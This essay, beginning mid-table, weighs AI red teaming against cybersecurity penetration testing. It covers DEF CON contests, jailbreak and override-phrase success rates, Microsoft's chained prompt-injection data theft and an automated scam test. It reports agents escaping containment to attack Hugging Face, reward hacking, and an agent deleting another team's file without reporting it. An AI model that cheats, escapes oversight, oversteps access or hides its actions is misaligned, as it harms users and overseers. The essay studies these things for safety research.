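| assert that an invented place is real | 1,069 | 61% |
| reveal the card number, or grant administrator rights | 3,728 | more than half |
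| invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| treat majority and minority groups inconsistently through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| assert that some group of people is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Some challenges specified what counted as proof. Several kinds of misinformation had to be checkable against Wikipedia, and a contradiction had to be clear to an independent third party. The slides do not explain how graders made harder decisions, such as whether a model's answer excused forced child labour. A grader can check a sum in seconds, so some of the gap between 76 and 20 percent may come from the grading rather than the models.

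Familiar tricks rarely worked. All 580 attempts that told a model to ignore its previous instruction failed. Prompts that began "You are a", a common way to assign a role, succeeded in 9.8 percent of 2,413 attempts. Including a falsehood in the question was far more effective. One player asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected its economy, and the model wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. People often make such mistakes innocently, and the organisers' report concluded that "it is hard to distinguish an attack from acceptable use".

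A contest like this can show that a failure is possible, and thousands of conversations can help separate recurring failures from flukes. It cannot show how often ordinary users will encounter those failures, because the players were trying to cause them and chose which ones to pursue. It also provides little evidence about which company's model is safest. According to the report, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the dataset did not label answers by company. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection.

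The organisers invited the public partly because, when AI companies test behind closed doors, the people who built a model also decide what to test and whether it has passed. The organisers accepted that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but argued that the people on whom a technology will be used should have a say in evaluating it. They also argued that bias and other social harms depend on context, so a large and varied group will recognise more of them than a small professional team. This is plausible, though it applies better to finding bad output than to breaking into systems, where an extra thousand beginners might add little. But visitors to a hacker convention are not very representative of the public, even with the 220 students whom SeedAI flew in from 18 states. Google and Cohere, whose models were among those tested, also supplied authors for the report, which says that they carried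 out the analysis independently.

### The 2024 contest and the meaning of a flaw

The next year's event, Generative Red Team 2, was smaller and more demanding. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as less flashy and more procedural. Participants tested a single model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate program meant to filter out harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written partly by members of the judging panel, reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

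A flaw here meant unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The standard was OLMo's model card, the developer's published statement of what the model is for, how it performs and where it falls short. Each report had to show that the problem was important, was supported by evidence and contradicted the card. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet, so the results are better evidence about how to handle flaw reports than about OLMo's quality.

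One bad answer was usually not enough to disprove a card's claim. If a card claims that a filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through, even if the claim is true. Ten successes in 20 would be strong evidence against the claim, provided the requests were typical of those it covers. In a penetration test, a single working break-in is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. One participant, Farley, said in *GRT2 Review* that his first day taught him to generate more data and use simple maths to challenge the card's statistics.

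Many of the hackers arrived with single jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The judges sent most of these back, then added a $50 prize for interesting single examples alongside the $500 prize for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers had reused templates, so at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying the small prize for them. One security engineer, frustrated by the returned submissions and the end of the small prize, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

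While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction. Participants could not see this setup, and many of their reports reflected it. Judging these as flaws in "the model" would have been misleading, so McGregor and colleagues want developers to document the performance of the whole system.

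Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel responded by changing the card to exclude that use. The model's behavior did not change. Weissman had accepted that a flaw may lie in the policy and not its enforcement, so correcting the policy is a legitimate repair. But it is also easy, and a developer that judges reports about its own model could dismiss awkward findings by excluding the uses they concern. The Allen Institute had staff on the panel, though volunteers helped participants to argue their side.

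Even a clear card would not have settled every case, because whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on the laws and customs of the user's country. Judging other reports required knowledge of law or chemistry, and the panel was lucky to have access to suitable experts. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer that cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training its model to refuse it.

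## Where the comparison fails for model behaviour, 2024 to 2026

The organisers of the 2024 contest tested a model together with its filter, and the connection between the two was one of the weak points. Sinha and colleagues argued in September 2025 that AI red teams usually miss such faults because they concentrate on the model alone. Chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents (systems in which a model takes actions, such as running code or sending email) all place one or more models inside layers of ordinary software. An attacker takes the easiest way in, through either the model or the software around it. Sinha and colleagues therefore want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming.

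### The case for a single discipline

Part of the evidence is a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in computer security. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. But no AI paper covered scanning or exploiting conventional software, or the work that comes before an engagement, such as agreeing on its scope. Some of this split probably comes from how papers are labelled, since people call a paper AI red teaming because it attacks a model. Published papers are also a poor guide to practice, because a researcher with a new jailbreak has no client to agree terms with, and professional testers often have to keep their findings private.

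AI red teaming still suffers from skipping steps that are standard in penetration testing. Many jailbreak researchers don't state a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. These researchers may then put great effort into extracting instructions that anyone could find with a web search. Leading AI companies' usage policies often don't give good-faith testers the protection that rules of engagement would. Coordinated disclosure is also inconsistent. When researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models, OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it.

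Microsoft's experience supports the argument about whole systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the company's AI red team learned from more than 80 operations. One of them resembles what Weissman called beading. The testers wrote prompts in less widely used languages to discover the names of internal functions. They then used a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, to make the model write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them users' private data.

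In another operation, a service that used generative AI ran an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could exploit it by uploading a specially made video file and reach the service's internal resources. Testers who only typed prompts into the model would have missed this flaw. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so they are evidence that such flaws occur, but not of how common they are.

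The comparison with penetration testing works best when there is a definite boundary to breach. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an environment meant to keep them offline, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

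Using OpenAI's strongest models to test containment is close to a tiger team's job. Testers can check whether a model opened a connection to the outside without having to judge whether anything is offensive. As in penetration testing, a failed break-out gives the owner little evidence of security unless the testers are at least as skilled as the likely attackers. OpenAI's strongest models meet that condition until the company trains a stronger one, which the containment then has to hold. The arrangement also depends on the testing models reporting what they find.

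### Rules that do not cover every answer

Much of what a language model writes isn't covered by rules as precise as those in a security policy. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked what AI red teaming meant and what role it could play in regulation. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and rate its severity without much argument, but whether a model's answer is harmful is often subjective, and testers need a detailed policy to decide.

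Even cheating can be hard to define. AI researchers say a model is reward hacking when it games the scoring of a task instead of doing the work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a programming task in which agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored where they could reach them, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit may have come from training, but was unsure whether looking for answers that don't exist is really cheating.

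One response is to write the missing rule. The British government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating only if it leaves the agreed scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another language model to read the full record of each run and flag violations. Since this monitor may miss some, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. Weissman recognised that security policies have gaps too.

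The reply works better for actions than for words. "Do not open this folder" is easy to write and to check, while a rule against bad medical advice needs a doctor to apply it. A fixed list also leaves out harms nobody has thought of yet, and part of a red team's job is to find them. Microsoft's team, for example, tested whether a model could run a telephone scam, an idea they would not have got from any existing benchmark. They wrote a prompt that got the model to accept the aim and gave it some persuasion techniques, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs. The result was an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

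### Failure as a rate

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A tester therefore needs to know how often a failure happens in order to judge how much it matters or whether a fix has worked.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.3 percent, the chance of no failures in 1,000 runs is 0.997<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 5 percent, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at most about 0.3 percent.

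| Runs with no failure | Highest true rate still allowed, at 95% confidence | Chance that a fault occurring in 1% of runs goes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

The last column matters most for repairs. If a fault occurs in 1 percent of runs and the developer doesn't fix it, a retest of 100 runs will still show no failures 37 percent of the time. The middle column matters more for popular products, because a failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

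These estimates are too optimistic if the runs influence each other. Vaid (2026) experimented with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, and many of them could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Agents in such a network are therefore not independent trials. In the extreme case where 1,000 agents form ten groups and all the agents in a group behave alike, a test with no failures amounts to only ten observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to about 26 percent.

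A larger problem is that the limit holds only for the kind of inputs the tester sampled. If an odd phrase makes a model fail every time but appears in only one ordinary prompt in a billion, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who knows the phrase will succeed on every attempt. The trap door in Multics posed the same problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make the model produce it.

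Attackers can also keep trying. In a contest held in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a security startup, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents misbehave, or about 3.4 percent. Yet The Decoder reports that every system in the contest broke its own security rules under attack. In the November 2026 contest, attacks on the hardest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded in only 0.3 percent of attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would still have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

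Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some are much better than others. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people in the November contest broke any model. The average rate probably overstates the danger from a beginner and understates it from an expert.

Chance also plays a part in conventional computer security, where some flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally. Testers can also automate their work to estimate how likely a failure is. Microsoft built a free tool, PyRIT, partly for this purpose. It sends prompts in bulk, varies them and scores the answers. The penetration tester's standard of a single working attack is still the right one where an attacker can retry easily and needs only one success. Failure rates matter more for ordinary users, who aren't searching for the worst answer.

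### Retraining as a repair

Microsoft dealt with the FFmpeg flaw by installing a secure version and isolating the program from the network. Retraining a model is less precise because it changes behaviour across many prompts at once, and it may introduce new problems. Testers also know little about why a particular prompt worked, so if it fails after retraining, they can't infer that similar prompts will fail too.

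Some weaknesses have long been hard to fix. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a program misidentify what the image shows. Sinha and colleagues judge that the field has made little progress on this problem. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall or repair the copies.

Sinha and colleagues reply that people in computer security also live with unrepairable flaws, such as Spectre and those in the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The protocol is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. AI developers could likewise rely on layers of defence, and testers could record each persistent weakness as a class and list its individual attacks separately, much as the CWE and CVE lists do.

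Spectre shows that a profession can cope with flaws it cannot remove. But it is an exception in computer security, where a small change to the code is often enough to fix a flaw, so it doesn't show that the two fields are in the same position. Anderson's panel thought "penetrate and patch" was a losing strategy even when the patches worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used to train its Phi-3 models. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a once-rampant flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Better design and extra defences made buffer overflows much less of a problem without eliminating them.

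Their advice on design may be more useful than the forecast. They tell developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text may output anything, including any private information in its input, and then to limit what the model can reach. The reference monitor similarly left the large program untrusted and had a small one check its requests. The approach suits an agent that opens files or makes payments, but it does little for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because no small, fully tested program can tell whether the advice is sound.

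### Harm without an intruder

Penetration testers play attackers, but Microsoft's AI red team also plays ordinary users. In one operation, the team posed to a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who said they intended to harm themselves. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand to check for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, though most safety research assumes an attacker.

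Gray Swan also tests for some of these harms. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7 percent for dark patterns (manipulative tactics). In both cases the user has done nothing wrong, so a log of attempted break-ins would not record the harm.

The model may also misbehave on its own. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Across 20 models, cheating rates on Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

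Gray Swan's benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash is such an average, though Faisal describes it as the share of scenarios in which the model cheated. Each scenario contributes up to four percentage points, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0 percent, about the same as the 4.1 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer would want to know which pattern a score reflects, because a model that cheated occasionally in all 25 scenarios could score the same.

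The uncertainty is also large, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be. The figures come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and agents doing other work may cheat more or less often. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Penetration testers have a similar conflict with clients whose repeat business they want.

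Defenders of the comparison can point out that organisations have always had to guard against their own staff. Sinha and colleagues liken a misbehaving model to an untrustworthy employee, although in 2025 they thought such models posed very little risk so far or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The attack on Hugging Face has made that judgement out of date. It also supports their wider case, because the agents broke out of one ordinary computer system and attacked another, and security teams know how to defend such systems.

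But a tester who plays a dishonest employee starts with a goal, such as stealing the payroll, and looks for a way to reach it. The agent that deleted the shared file had no hostile goal for a tester to imitate. To find behaviour like this, testers have to give a model ordinary work and watch what it does, which is more like supervising staff than breaking in.

### Merging, separating or widening the field

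Sinha and colleagues accept many of these differences but still want to merge the two fields. They think it would be easier and cheaper to extend the existing tools, disclosure procedures and professional rules than to start again. Computer security has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and networked devices. CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, takes a similar position in *AI Red Teaming*, which classes AI red teaming as a form of software testing and warns AI evaluators against duplicating existing work.

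Other researchers want separate institutions for AI, with bounty schemes under different rules and dedicated centres for reporting flaws. They fear that following computer security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. CSET argues more narrowly that testing a model with prompts and testing a network need different environments and skills, and that neither can replace the other. That is true, but one organisation could employ people who do each. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend bringing in psychologists, chemists or virologists when the risks require their expertise.

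Much of the dispute is therefore about who receives the reports and writes the rules. A centre run by security specialists would struggle with a complaint about legal advice, as the judges did in 2024. A separate AI centre would struggle with Microsoft's chained attack, which began with prompts and ended with stolen data. Merging the two centres seems better for agents and other systems with access to files, money or networks. The case for separate judges is stronger when the only question is whether an answer was acceptable.

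Majumdar and colleagues think both kinds of testing begin too late. They would have red teams question a project at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At the data stage, it would check whether the training data leaves out certain groups, and after deployment it would look for gradual changes in behaviour. Testing of the model itself would continue alongside this work, and each would guide the other. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also calls for scrutiny of the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it, as well as the prompts.

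Extending red teaming to a company's assumptions would catch mistakes that no prompt can reveal, such as a decision to use a chatbot where people need a trained adviser. It would also make red teaming much harder to buy and to check. Weissman had trouble defining the end of a test on one computer system, and a review of a company's assumptions has no obvious end either. Outsiders would need access to meetings and plans that companies rarely share. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan requires organisational changes, and that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave unpredictably and depend heavily on their social setting.
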